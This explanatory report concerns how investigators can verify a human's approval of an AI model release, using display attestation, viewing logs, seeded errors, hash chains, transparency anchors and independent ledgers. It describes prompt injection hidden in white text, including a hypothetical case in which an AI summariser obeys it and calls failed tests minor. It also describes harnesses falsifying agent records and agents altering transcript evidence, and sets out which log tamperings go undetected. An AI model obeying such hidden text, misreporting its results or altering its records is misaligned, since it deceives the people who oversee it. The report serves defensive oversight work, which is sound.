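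Showing the reviewer everything is a poor alternative. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) is about agents whose individual steps are all allowed but add up to something the user prohibited. A reviewer with a full log will see this only if they are willing to piece the steps together. The paper's solution is to arrange the same evidence around the consequence of the next step. For the release, the page could first state that approval would give the public a build with three known failures, and link each failure to its transcript.

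### Text that only the machine reads

Sometimes a person and an AI system get different content from the same file. In Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group, a lawsuit in Connecticut, Matthew Elliott, who represented himself, hid text in his court filings instructing any AI that reviewed them to agree with him. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* reported that the text was in a white 3-point font.

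Judge Walter Spader noticed unusual white space while reading the filings on paper. On 6 August 2026 he sanctioned Elliott in what appears to be the first US decision of its kind, according to *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026). The judge described the text as invisible to a human reader but "fully legible to any software that reads the document's text" (quoted in Berman, 2026, *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection*).

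The instructions had no effect because the court was not using AI to decide the matter. In *If your AI risk register says ‘human review', send it back*, Hopkins draws the wider lesson that reviewers cannot supervise what they cannot see.

In the release case, a transcript might contain an instruction in white text for any AI that reads it to describe the failed tests as minor. The AI that writes the summary follows the instruction. The reviewer opens the transcript, sees nothing unusual and approves. Every check passes because the manifest covers the hidden text and the display digest correctly covers the page.

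To look for such text, the company can save the exact text that the summarising AI received, use character recognition to extract the words from the reviewer's image, and flag any words that appear only in the AI's version. Recognition errors will cause some false alarms.

Another option is to convert every transcript to plain text in one colour and size before any person or machine reads it, which makes white text visible. Invisible Unicode characters can still hide content or push it off the screen, so the card that Kodathala and colleagues designed replaces long runs of blank characters with a marker showing how many there were. Restricting documents to ASCII, as Josang and Alfayyadh did, would remove the invisible Unicode characters, but it would also remove accented letters such as é.

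### Protected displays and second devices

All these methods rely on the program that draws the page. In February 2025, thieves exploited this kind of reliance to steal about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea.

Several Bybit employees had to sign each transfer from the wallet, using another company's web page. The attackers had altered the page's code so that it displayed a routine transfer between Bybit's own wallets, but the data it sent for signing gave the attackers control of the wallet. The signatures were genuine. The employees made them with separate hardware devices, but these showed the transaction in a technical form that was hard to interpret.

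A fixed renderer might have stopped this attack. If the altered page had attested to the routine transfer it displayed, a check before execution would have rebuilt the text from the signed data and found a mismatch. But attackers who knew about the check could have made the page attest to the real transaction while displaying the false one. To stop them, the signers would have needed a readable display that the page didn't control.

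Some phones have such a display. Schrock points to Android Protected Confirmation, available on supported devices running Android 9 or later. It draws a text prompt through a protected part of the phone, so an ordinary app cannot change the words on the screen. Whoever checks the approval has to verify that the signing key requires this kind of confirmation. They also have to make sure the prompt includes everything important, because an app can attach extra data that the phone does not display.

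For the release, the prompt could read "Release build r7 with 3 failed tests? Evidence 7b2e." This protects the most important facts but not the report or the transcripts, which the reviewer still reads in the company's software. The company's server may also write the prompt, and if it sends "1 failed test", the phone will display that false number. Whoever enforces the release policy should therefore rebuild the prompt from the evidence before accepting the signature.

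The measured benefit of a second device is small so far. Kodathala and colleagues compared approval on a phone with approval on a trusted card on the agent's own computer, and the results were the same in 137 of 140 scripted comparisons. The other three differed because only the phone version let people approve similar actions in advance. But the researchers did not test a tampered computer display, where a separate screen should help most. The Bybit theft suggests that a separate screen helps only if people can read what it shows.

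A second screen also needs an independent data source. If the company's server feeds both the reviewer's laptop and phone, altering that server can put the same false number on both. The outside party that registers the release could send the number of failed tests directly to the phone, but it would need access to the test results, which the company may want to keep private.

Even with a protected display, someone may have compromised the display hardware or may be threatening the reviewer. Schrock accepts that no purely digital record can rule out a false display.

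The investigator most needs to know who controls the program that signs the display attestation. If the company wrote the review software and holds its attestation key, the investigator has to trust the company's own account of what the screen showed. With a protected phone display, the investigator instead has to trust the phone's manufacturer, which has no stake in whether build r7 ships.

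## What viewing records show about the reviewer's attention

Even if the investigator trusts the program that drew the page, a display binding covers only what appeared on the screen. The reviewer may have studied the page for 15 minutes or gone out for coffee. Review software can narrow this down by logging what happened between the delivery of the evidence and the decision. For the release, the log might contain these invented entries:

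| Time | Event | What it supports | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:09:30 | Delivered: the evidence view reaches the reviewer's account | The reviewer could have opened it | Whether anyone did |
| 14:10:00 | Opened | Somebody using the account loaded the page | Who it was |
| 14:11:20 | Page reached: end of the results table | The whole table passed across the screen | Whether anyone read it |
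| 14:13:05 | File expanded: one transcript, parts 1 to 6 of 50 | Somebody wanted more than the summary, and 44 parts never appeared | Whether they understood the six parts |
| 14:10:00 to 14:25:04 | Time in focus: 9 minutes 10 seconds | The review window was the active one for that long | Whether anyone was at the desk |
| 14:18:40 | Question asked: "Did anyone rerun the second failed test?" | Somebody knew that a second test had failed | Whether the answer affected the decision |
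| 14:25:04 | Decision: approve | The account approved at this time | Why |

The question is the best evidence of attention here because it depends on the report's content. Scrolling and waiting look the same whatever the content is.

### Why a short time proves more than a long one

Suppose the full report has 40 pages of 300 words each. At 240 words a minute, a typical speed for adults, it takes 50 minutes to read. A reviewer who approves it two seconds after opening it did not read it in that time. They may have read a printed copy earlier, so the investigator should ask. Without such an explanation, the log is strong evidence that the reviewer did not read the report.

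Fifteen minutes with the window open is much weaker evidence in the other direction, because an absent reviewer can produce the same entry. The difference can be put in numbers:

odds of reading after seeing the log = odds before × P(log entry if read) / P(log entry if not read)

Suppose that one careful reader in 1,000 approves within two seconds, because they already know the report, and that one non-reader in five does. Suppose also that 80% of readers and 40% of non-readers keep the window open for 15 minutes. If the investigator starts at even odds, the probability of reading becomes:

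| Log entry | Ratio | Probability that the reviewer read the report |
|---|---|---|
| Approved after 2 seconds | 0.001 / 0.2 = 1/200 | 0.5% |
| Open for 15 minutes | 0.8 / 0.4 = 2 | 67% |

The percentages are invented, but any plausible ones give a similar imbalance.

A long viewing time can still set an upper limit on how much the reviewer read. Someone reading at 240 words a minute gets through 12 pages in 15 minutes, and about seven in the 9 minutes that the window was in focus. So the reviewer in the release case cannot have read all 40 pages during this session.

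### 1.2 seconds per claim at Cigna

The best-known dispute over review times concerns the US health insurer Cigna. Its PxDx software (for "procedure to diagnosis") checks whether Cigna covers the billed test or treatment for the diagnosis on a doctor's bill. If it doesn't, one of Cigna's doctors signs a denial. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that these doctors had denied over 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said that the doctors signed in batches without seeing patient records, and one former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 ..."

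ProPublica explained in a later article that the 1.2 seconds came from internal spreadsheets that tracked how fast the doctors worked. A few careful reviews among thousands of instant ones could still produce that average, but the doctors could not have read most of the files.

Cigna (2023) called the coverage inaccurate and described PxDx as a way to pay doctors faster. In a list of eight points, it said that it used the process for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, only after treatment, and that it paid 94% of the claims automatically. It also said that the software only matches codes and involves no AI, and that Cigna's doctors review the claims whose codes do not match. Cigna did not give a different review time in any of the eight points.

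The two sides disagree mainly about what the doctor's signature means. If a denial requires only a mismatch between two codes, 1.2 seconds may be enough to confirm it, but then the signature adds little to the software's result. Cigna told patients by letter that a test was not "medically necessary", which sounds like a doctor's judgement. One patient contested such a denial for a $350 vitamin D test, and an outside doctor who read the medical record found the test justified.

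A lawsuit over PxDx is still in progress. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In the same filing, the parties proposed that between October 2026 and March 2027 they would file their arguments on whether the case can be a class action.

### What hospital access logs can measure

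Hospitals have years of experience with viewing records, because certified electronic health records in the US must log who views, edits or prints any part of a patient's file. Lawyers use these logs in malpractice cases, as the *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia* notes. The logs are good at recording when something happened. In 101 clinic visits, the login and logout times in the log were, on average, close to those researchers measured with stopwatches, according to *Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool*.

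Turning these events into reading time requires guesswork. If three minutes pass between two clicks in an electronic health record, the doctor may have been reading a note or may have left the room, and someone has to decide how to count the gap. *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* (Rule, Melnick and Apathy, 2022) reviewed 102 studies and found that only eight reported checking whether their measures were valid.

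The two large US vendors count active use differently. Epic's system stops counting after five seconds without mouse or keyboard activity, according to the *National Comparison of Ambulatory Physician Electronic Health Record Use Across Specialties*. Cerner's counts the time between logged events if they are less than 45 seconds apart, according to a 2022 correction to the review by Rule and colleagues. Suppose the reviewer in the release case reads attentively for 15 minutes and scrolls every 40 seconds. If the software logs every scroll, Epic's rule gives about two minutes of active use and Cerner's gives 15. An investigator who doesn't know which rule the software uses could wrongly conclude that the reviewer was careless.

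Researchers can learn what a log's entries mean by performing known actions and checking what the log records. Amroze, Field and colleagues (2019), in *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs*, had a doctor open alerts about simulated patients while a data manager looked for the matching codes. They then studied real alerts about the medicines of older patients who had just left hospital. Doctors went straight to the patient's record after opening only 208 of 616 alerts. The other alerts stayed on the screen for a median of 15 seconds. Doctors were more likely to look further when the alert recommended something specific, such as a test, than when it only gave information.

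A reviewer may know what a file contains without having opened it. *Electronic health record note review in an outpatient specialty clinic* (Chen, Hribar and colleagues, 2021) examined 9,775 follow-up visits to an eye clinic and found that in 51.6% of them the eye doctor opened no note from an earlier eye visit. The researchers warn against concluding that the care was inadequate, because assistants had often read the notes first and templates copied older information into the new note. In the release case, the reviewer might have learned about a transcript from a colleague. The log would then show that the reviewer relied on that colleague, and the company should record that reliance too.

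### Approval fatigue and automation bias

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering too many requests. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, and it can affect a reviewer even on the first request of the day.

Hospital pop-up alerts show how fatigue builds up. The *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites research in which staff ignored as many as 96% of alerts. At one health system, 53,106 pop-ups a month took about 71 hours of staff time, an average of 4.8 seconds per pop-up.

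AI coding agents ask for permission in much the same way. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the whole plans the agent presents. Among active users of the command-line version, 49.5% have set up a rule that lets some commands run without approval.

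The 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If only one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who makes no mistakes will approve 99.9% of them. To test whether users notice dangerous commands, researchers have to show them some.

In an Anthropic experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved, but missed six that testers refused. Both the testers and the classifier let through 110 commands, about one in ten.

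Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The drop suggests fatigue, but that explains only part of the failure, because even early on they missed about five out of six dangerous commands.

The experiment probably overstates how often people miss danger in their own work, since the testers had no code to lose. Anthropic also published it to support replacing most permission requests with the classifier. Still, the gap is so large that a click on "approve" in a long session is poor evidence of judgement. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions.

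Reviewers do better when they know the subject and expect mistakes. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The clinicians could check the text against their memory of the visit, but the reviewer of a safety evaluation did not watch the tests. Omissions may be especially hard to spot.

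Review time reveals little about how people use AI-written text. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, a study of 919 messages answered by 100 doctors, replies that used a substantial part of the AI's draft took 153 seconds and replies written from a blank page took 157. The doctors may have spent that time checking the draft, rewriting it or looking up the patient, and the total time can't distinguish between these activities.

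### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a deliberate mistake inserted to test whether reviewers notice it. Airports test screeners this way by projecting images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real luggage. Schrock recommends similar drills for people who approve AI agents' actions, with the reviewers' consent.

The choice of error determines what the test measures. The squirrel sentences in Draft One are absurd, so an officer can catch them by reading the text without comparing it with the video. A summary that lists one failed test when the linked results contain three would measure whether the reviewer checks the summary against its sources.

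It also takes many seeded errors to judge one person. Someone who catches 80% of errors will catch 14 in a row with a probability of

0.8¹⁴ = 0.044

so a reviewer has to catch 14 out of 14 before the company can claim, with 95% confidence, that their true rate is above 80%. A safety lead who sees one seeded error a month would need more than a year. Results for a whole team come faster, but they describe the team's usual attention and not this reviewer's attention at 14:25.

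Seeding false content into real evidence also makes it harder for an investigator to tell a real mismatch from a drill. If the reviewer's screen showed "1 failed test" and the stored report contains three, the company could claim afterwards that the false number was a drill. To prevent this, the company can give an outside party a salted commitment to each seeded error before the review, and reveal it afterwards. A false number without a commitment then counts as a real mismatch. The software must also block any approval of a seeded view and present the correct evidence for a new decision.

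### Written reasons and findings recorded first

A written reason can show that the reviewer knew what they were approving. "Looks good" could accompany any report, so the form should include a question specific to the report under review, such as why the company can release build r7 despite the second failed test. The answer should be part of the signed approval, so that nobody can improve it after an accident. But a reviewer can ask a language model to write the answer, which is then no better evidence of what the reviewer knew than a click on an approval button.

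Recording the reviewer's own finding before showing the AI's conclusion gives stronger evidence. For the release, this could work as follows:

1. The software picks ten transcripts from the evaluation platform's files, covering all five runs, and hides the AI's verdicts and summary.
2. It tells the reviewer that three of the ten contain dangerous answers and asks which three.
3. The reviewer signs the answer, and the software gets a timestamp token for it.
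4. Only then does the software display the AI's verdicts and the summary.
5. If the reviewer and the AI disagree about a transcript, the reviewer explains the difference before deciding.

A reviewer who guesses has a one in 120 chance of naming the right three transcripts out of ten, so a correct answer is much better evidence of reading than a record that the window was open for 15 minutes. The reviewer also has no AI verdict to rely on while reading, which reduces automation bias. Because the sample covers all five runs, the reviewer learns that the report left out four of them.

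The investigator still needs proof that the summary was hidden until the reviewer answered. The company's software could have shown it early, or a colleague could have sent it. An outside party can guard against early display by the software by encrypting the summary and holding the key until it receives the reviewer's signed answer. Nobody can stop a determined reviewer from giving the transcripts to another AI model.

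### Gaming, surveillance and delay

Anyone who knows that the software measures time can leave the window open, and a script can scroll through a transcript. A minimum reading time makes this worse, because careless reviewers then know how long to wait. A cluster of approvals just after a five-minute minimum is a warning sign. Schrock suggests monitoring the distribution of signing times and how often reviewers refuse. Very fast signatures point to approval without review, and a reviewer who never refuses either receives only harmless requests or approves them without really reviewing them. Answering content questions and catching seeded errors are harder to fake than viewing time, provided that reviewers cannot predict the questions or errors.

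Employees also have reason to fear these records, because a manager can use the same data to demand speed. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes a monthly dashboard that compared more than 70 of Cigna's doctors. It listed four minutes as the time for a prior authorization, a request to approve treatment in advance. The reporters reproduced most of the doctors' scores by multiplying the number of cases by the listed times and dividing by the hours worked. By that formula, a doctor who spent eight minutes on every such request would score 50%.

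Debby Day, one of the doctors, said she found errors in the case files and took the time to correct them. Cigna put her on an improvement plan that required a score of at least 70% and warned that she could lose her job. Cigna replied that the four minutes were an average, not a limit, that it used the dashboard mainly to plan staffing, and that it expected thorough reviews. It called Day a disgruntled former employee.

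Shi and DiFranzo (2026) also note in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that accountability records can raise surveillance concerns and provoke resistance. A company can limit the harm by logging only the review window, encrypting the log, and letting an outside party release it only in a dispute. It can also bar managers from using the log in performance reviews. The log can also help reviewers if the company later blames them for missing a transcript, because it may show that the software never delivered it.

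Delay is the hardest objection to answer, because real review takes time. Reading ten transcripts could take longer than the 15 minutes the reviewer spent on the whole release. Shi and DiFranzo cite research in which interruptions helped only when they made people engage with the decision, so forced pauses alone achieve little. Schrock's draft would therefore reserve human approval for rare, high-risk actions and leave the rest to fixed rules. A programmer who gets a hundred permission requests a day can't give each one the afternoon of reading that a company can give to a model release every few weeks.

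## Who keeps the log and what its seals prove

The viewing events, the approval and the timestamp tokens from the release case go into a log, usually on the company's own servers. The investigator reads the log six months later, so the company has plenty of time to change it. The usual protection is a hash chain, and an example with four entries is enough to show which changes it reveals.

### A chain of four entries

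Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, a draft logging format for AI agents, defines the digest that links entry N to the entry before it as

prev_hash(N) = SHA-256(canonical form of entry N − 1)

For the release, the chain could look like this, again with invented digests cut to four characters:

| Entry | Content | Digest of the previous entry | Digest of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02, report 51d3 finished | None | 3c81 |
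| 2 | 14:09, manifest 7b2e frozen | 3c81 | d9f4 |
| 3 | 14:25, reviewer approves 7b2e | d9f4 | 60ae |
| 4 | 15:00, build r7 released | 60ae | b217 |

The last digest, b217, is the head of the chain, and it depends on all four entries. To check the chain, the investigator hashes each entry and compares the result with the value stored in the next one.

Suppose that after an accident someone at the company tampers with the log, for example to replace the manifest with 5c09, which belongs to a more cautious report:

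| Change | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| Edit entry 2 to say 5c09 | Fails: entry 2 now hashes to e7a0, but entry 3 still contains d9f4 |
| Delete entry 3 | Fails: entry 4 contains 60ae, but the entry now before it hashes to d9f4 |
| Cut off entry 4 | Passes: entries 1 to 3 form a valid chain |
| Write 5c09 into entries 2 and 3, then recompute every later digest | Passes: all the links match, though the head is now 48fa |

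If the reviewer had withdrawn the approval in a fifth entry, the company could delete that entry and leave a valid chain of four in which the approval still stands. In *BioFirewall*, which describes software for screening AI agents' plans to edit genomes, Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) explain that every beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so a log with its last entries removed looks like one that never had them. They concede that their own log, as released, reveals accidental damage and tampering by people without special access, but not a rewrite by whoever administers it.

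*Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026), an article about an open-source logging tool, describes a remedy in which a witness outside the operator's control regularly stores the number of entries and the head digest. A witness that the company runs itself proves nothing to anyone else. If an outside witness has stored "4 entries, head b217", the shortened chain matches neither value and the rebuilt chain has a different head. The count also helps after the log has grown, because it identifies the fourth entry as the one that must still hash to b217.

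Sharif's format ends each session with a closing entry that contains a digest of the whole session and normally the number of entries. A log without this entry counts as unfinished, so removing the end of a log is detectable unless the company then writes a new closing entry. Sharif therefore recommends storing the session digest in a separate system.

The format also permits deletions, for instance when privacy law requires them. A placeholder replaces the deleted entry and records its original digest, so the chain still connects. The investigator can see that someone removed an entry but has to take the company's word for the reason.

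### Merkle trees and inclusion proofs

To check entry 3 against the head of a plain chain, the investigator also needs every later entry, and some of those may be confidential. A Merkle tree of the same four entries avoids this:

```
92d5 (root)
  4a6e
    3c81  entry 1
    d9f4  entry 2
  f30c
    60ae  entry 3
    b217  entry 4
```

Suppose an outside party holds the root, 92d5. To prove that the approval was in the log, the company hands over entry 3 and two digests, b217 and 4a6e. The investigator then does three calculations:

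1. Hash entry 3, which gives 60ae.
2. Hash 60ae together with b217, which gives f30c.
3. Hash 4a6e together with f30c, which gives 92d5.

The result matches the root, so this check, called an inclusion proof, shows that the approval was in the log when the company sent the root to the outside party.

A tree can also prove that nobody has rewritten the older part of a log. At 14:10, when the log had only two entries, its root was 4a6e. If the outside party saved that value, the company can later hand over f30c, the hash covering the entries added since. The outside party then hashes 4a6e and f30c together and gets 92d5, the root of the longer log, which shows that the log still begins with the same two entries.

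Neither proof reveals a fork, in which two versions of a log share a beginning and then diverge. The company might give the investigator a log in which entry 3 is an approval and its insurer a log in which entry 3 is a refusal. Both versions pass every check, and only someone who compares their heads or roots can notice the difference.

### Where to put the anchor

An anchor is a copy of the log's current digest held outside the operator's control. It can expose a log that has been shortened or rebuilt, and sometimes one that has been forked. The simplest anchor is an email to a customer or auditor giving the current digest and the number of entries. The company should sign the email so that the recipient cannot later claim to have received different values.

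A timestamping authority gives the head a reliable date, as it did for the evidence manifest. But the authority doesn't compare one customer's digests with each other, so it will stamp both versions of a fork.

A transparency log is a public or shared log that many organisations write to and anyone with access can check. The best-known kind records the certificates that browsers use to recognise genuine websites. The IETF standard *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* explains that these logs let a website's owner discover a false certificate but do not stop anyone from issuing one. The same mechanism could record any other data. Under the IETF's 2021 draft of the standard, anyone who has a log's signed promise to include a certificate can later demand an inclusion proof. Failure to supply one is evidence against the log's operator.

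Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, extend this idea to signed statements about products, and list release approvals among their examples. The architecture, called SCITT, became an internet standard in June 2026. For the release, it would work as follows:

1. The company signs a statement that contains the approval's digest and names build r7 as its subject. The approval itself can stay private.
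2. The transparency service checks the signature and its own published registration policy.
3. It adds the statement to a log that nobody may edit, reorder or fork.
4. It returns a receipt with an inclusion proof, which anyone can check without contacting the service.

The investigator can then ask the service for every statement about build r7. This would expose a company that had registered both an approval and a refusal, or eight different safety reports. But the company chooses each subject's name, so it could register the unwanted statements under another one. The rule against forks also needs enforcement. To detect that the service had kept two versions of its log, an auditor would have to compare one version with receipts from people who had seen the other.

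Software for SCITT is still changing. *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) Reference APIs* (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026), which describes the programming interface, was still a draft in May.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) argue in *Agent Flight Recorder* that, of the anchors they compared, only a public blockchain works when two organisations in a dispute have not agreed in advance whom to trust. They think a hash chain on storage that cannot be overwritten is enough for a company's internal audits. If both sides have already chosen an auditor, a transparency log or timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler.

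Even with a blockchain, the investigator must know beforehand which account on the chain belongs to the company. Otherwise, the company could anchor one history under one account and a different history under another.

| Anchor | Who has to be honest | Does it expose a fork? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer or auditor | The recipient | Only if recipients of different versions compare them | Almost nothing |
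| Timestamping authority | The authority | No | Low |
| Transparency log | The log's operator, unless others check it | Yes, if both versions are registered under one subject | Low |
| Public blockchain | No single party | Yes, if the company has one known account | Less than a cent to about $7 per anchor |

An investigator of AI releases would usually not need a blockchain, because a regulator or a contract can specify a transparency log before any dispute begins.

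### Measuring each layer

Bindschaedler and colleagues built a recorder for AI agents and measured what each layer of protection adds. For every action, the recorder stores what the agent proposed, which rules the software checked, whether a person approved it, what ran and what changed. The approval field contains the approver's identity, the prompt they saw and the time. The researchers recommend adding a signature in real deployments.

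They tampered with a log of 10,000 generated events at ten positions, including the last two, and tried each kind of tampering against five versions of the recorder. The two versions without a hash chain detected nothing. The other three detected:

| Tampering | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle tree | Chain, tree and blockchain anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleted event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
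| Reordered events | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Forked log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The 90% means that the chain detected changes at nine of the ten positions. It missed the change to the last event because no later entry contained that event's digest. The Merkle tree detected that change because the recorder had already computed a digest for every event in the batch. None of the versions raised a false alarm.

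The simulated forger in these tests evidently did not recompute the later digests after each edit, or the plain chain would have missed all the edits. The Merkle tree would miss them too if the forger recomputed the digests and replaced the saved copies, so only the method in the last column is much use against the operator.

The full system is fast enough to be practical, taking a median of 48 microseconds per event. It stored 512 bytes per event, compared with 272 for a plain log. About one event in a hundred took much longer, up to roughly 30 milliseconds, because the recorder had to close a batch and sign the anchor.

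To estimate the cost of anchoring, the researchers sent 100 transactions to a test version of Base, a network that runs on top of Ethereum with much lower fees. Each used an average of 91,800 units of gas, the measure of work on which fees depend. With one anchor for every 100 events, 100,000 events need 1,000 anchors. At 0.01 gwei per unit (a gwei is a billionth of an ether) and $2,500 per ether, the cost is

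1,000 × 91,800 × 0.01 × 10⁻⁹ × $2,500 = $2.30

The number of events per anchor also determines how long an attacker can alter recent events before the blockchain fixes their digest. If the agent takes one action a second, the options for 100,000 events are:

| Events per anchor | Time before the next anchor | Cost on the cheaper network | Cost on Ethereum itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $22.95 | $68,850 |
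| 100 | 1 minute 40 seconds | $2.30 | $6,885 |
| 1,000 | 17 minutes | $0.23 | $689 |

Human approvals are much rarer than agents' actions, so a company that releases a model every few weeks can anchor each approval separately, for less than a cent on the cheaper network or about $7 on Ethereum itself. The company can also delay an anchor on purpose, so someone outside the company has to watch for gaps.

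The workloads were largely synthetic. The only real data came from 38 events across five runs of a coding agent, which the researchers used to check the speed measurements. None of those events was a human approval. The researchers also state that completeness is not a goal of the system. If an action never reaches the recorder, the batch does not show that it is missing.

### False records with valid seals

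A log can be false from the moment it is written. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in harnesses, the programs that run AI agents. A harness passes messages between the model and its tools and writes the record of the run. Anyone who later investigates a disputed run has only this record.

The researchers first had a language model read the source code of sixteen agent frameworks and quote a file and line for every verdict. None of the frameworks kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Thirteen had no such record at all, and three had only a log that the framework itself wrote. A model from another company also found none, and it gave the same detailed verdict for fifteen of the sixteen frameworks. The human check of the audit did not cover this question.

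Next, the researchers added a hash chain to aider, a coding harness, and made aider falsify its records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply. In another 14 it added an invented paragraph in which the agent reran the tests and they all passed. All 28 hash chains passed verification, because a chain protects whatever the harness writes, true or false.

Records can also be incomplete when nobody has tampered with them. SWE-agent, another coding harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sends several in one reply, the harness rejects the reply and prompts the model again, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In runs with GPT-5.5, the records looked complete, but 19 of 28 lacked tool calls that the model had made. In total, 37 of 412 calls (about 9%) were missing.

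### Readers rarely notice

Careful reading might seem like a substitute for a better log. To test this, Dai and colleagues took 115 records and altered one place in a copy of each, by removing a passage, changing one or inserting one. They refined the alterations until a strong model could not reliably pick out the altered copy with both versions side by side. Then they asked three models and twenty people whether each record had been altered:

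| Reader | Altered records called altered | Clean records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini's 85% is less impressive than it looks because it also often flagged clean records. Clumsier forgeries would be easier to spot, and newer models may do better, but even a better reader cannot detect an omission that leaves no trace.

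The records from the lying harness confirmed this. The researchers asked Sonnet and DeepSeek whether each record was a faithful account of the run. Sonnet called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek called 8 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, along with 11 of the 14 containing an invented paragraph and 11 of 14 honest ones. Sonnet caught the invented paragraph every time. Yet when asked only what had happened in the run, Sonnet repeated the invented test result as the agent's own report in all 14 cases.

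The models were good at a different task, naming the fault the agent was working on. Given the record, the code changes and the output of the failing test, they were correct in 74% to 91% of runs. An investigator who reads such a convincing explanation may think that the model has also checked the record. The models' answers similarly overstated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, how often something other than the agent's own words supported their evidence.

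### A second record outside the harness

The remedy in *Hearsay* is an independent record called a ledger. Any harness has to send requests to the model and act on the computer, so a separate program logs every request and reply, and every process started and file changed. Neither the agent nor the harness can write to the ledger, which matters because investigators of a 2026 incident documented agents' attempts to alter transcript evidence.

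Software then compares the ledger with the harness's record. If a message is only in the ledger, the harness left it out. If a passage is only in the harness's record, someone invented or changed it.

In the strictest test, the researchers fixed all the comparison rules before the runs took place. The checks detected 64 of 66 alterations: all 19 insertions, 16 of 17 changes and 29 of 30 omissions. They flagged no invented or changed text in the 84 clean records. In 15 of those records they found missing messages, which were the tool calls that SWE-agent had dropped. When the researchers compared clean records with the wrong run's ledger, the checks flagged every one, so the lack of false alarms was not due to lenient rules.

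In an earlier test, the checks flagged 109 of 115 alterations, but their false alarms are harder to judge. Some text in a record legitimately never reaches the model, so the checks need a list of exceptions, and the researchers wrote part of that list after reading the test records. The checks flagged 37 of 115 clean records when they used only the exceptions named beforehand, and one when they used the full list.

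The missed change in the strict test turned "FAILED" into "PASSED" in the last tool output of a run. The harness never sent that output back to the model, so the ledger of model traffic had no copy to compare it with. The end of the record is the weak point here, as it is in a hash chain.

The researchers also gave a language model the rules and the ledger and asked it to insert false text that the checks would miss. None of its 65 attempts with new text succeeded, but all 35 attempts that reused a genuine sentence from the same record did. In the release case, such reuse would be like copying the line "test 12 passed" to a place where test 12 had failed. After a one-line fix, the checks caught all 50 attempts in a second round, but they also wrongly flagged 2 of 21 clean records in one format.

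A harness can also send the same false information to both the model and the record. In 11 runs, altered software changed a failed test result to a pass before anyone saw it. The model traffic looked consistent, but the operating system had logged the test program's error exit code, and checking those codes exposed all 11.

The method assumes that whoever runs the ledger is honest, which the investigator cannot assume about the company. The investigator can instead check the ledger against a copy held outside the company. The model's supplier had stored all 708 requests and replies from the strict test, and each was byte-for-byte identical to the ledger's copy. For two harnesses tested later, the supplier returned copies of only about three quarters of the calls.

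The ledger needs to store only 1.08 times as much data as the records it checks, although the study's version stored 2.78 times as much. The program that logged the model traffic added about a millisecond to each call. The experiments covered coding tasks of up to seven minutes and included no human approvals, so the detection rates may not apply to approvals.

### Why a perfect seal cannot prove completeness

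Zhao et al. prove that no improvement to the seal can replace the second record. They assume that the audited party may leave actions out of its log but does not invent any, and that independent writers record accurately. Applied to releases, suppose the company claims that a person approved every June release beforehand, and the investigator has only the company's log. Two histories are possible:

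| | History A | History B |
|---|---|---|
| What the company released | r7 and r8, both approved | r7 and r8, both approved, and r9 without approval |
| What the log contains | r7 and r8 | r7 and r8 |
| The company's claim | True | False |

The proof takes three steps:

1. The company never logged r9, so the log consists of the same bytes in both histories. The signatures, the hash chain and any anchors are therefore the same too.
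2. A method that reads only these records must reach the same verdict in both histories.
3. "True" would be wrong in history B, and "false" would be wrong in history A. A method that never gives a wrong verdict must answer "undecidable".

The same argument applies to any log that only the company writes, because the company could always have left out one more release. Numbering the entries does not help, since an omitted release never gets a number. The argument fails once the investigator has an outside record that would differ between the two histories, such as a download site's list that includes r9.

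As in the external-email case, one proven violation is enough to disprove the claim, but confirming it requires records that would have shown any unapproved release.

The proof concerns certainty, and most investigations settle for less. Auditors often check a sample. If a log lacks 9% of the events, as SWE-agent's records did, an auditor who picks 32 events at random from an outside record and looks for them in the log will find at least one missing with a probability of

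1 − 0.91³² = 95%

But the sample has to come from the outside record. Picking 32 entries from the company's own log would never reveal a missing one.

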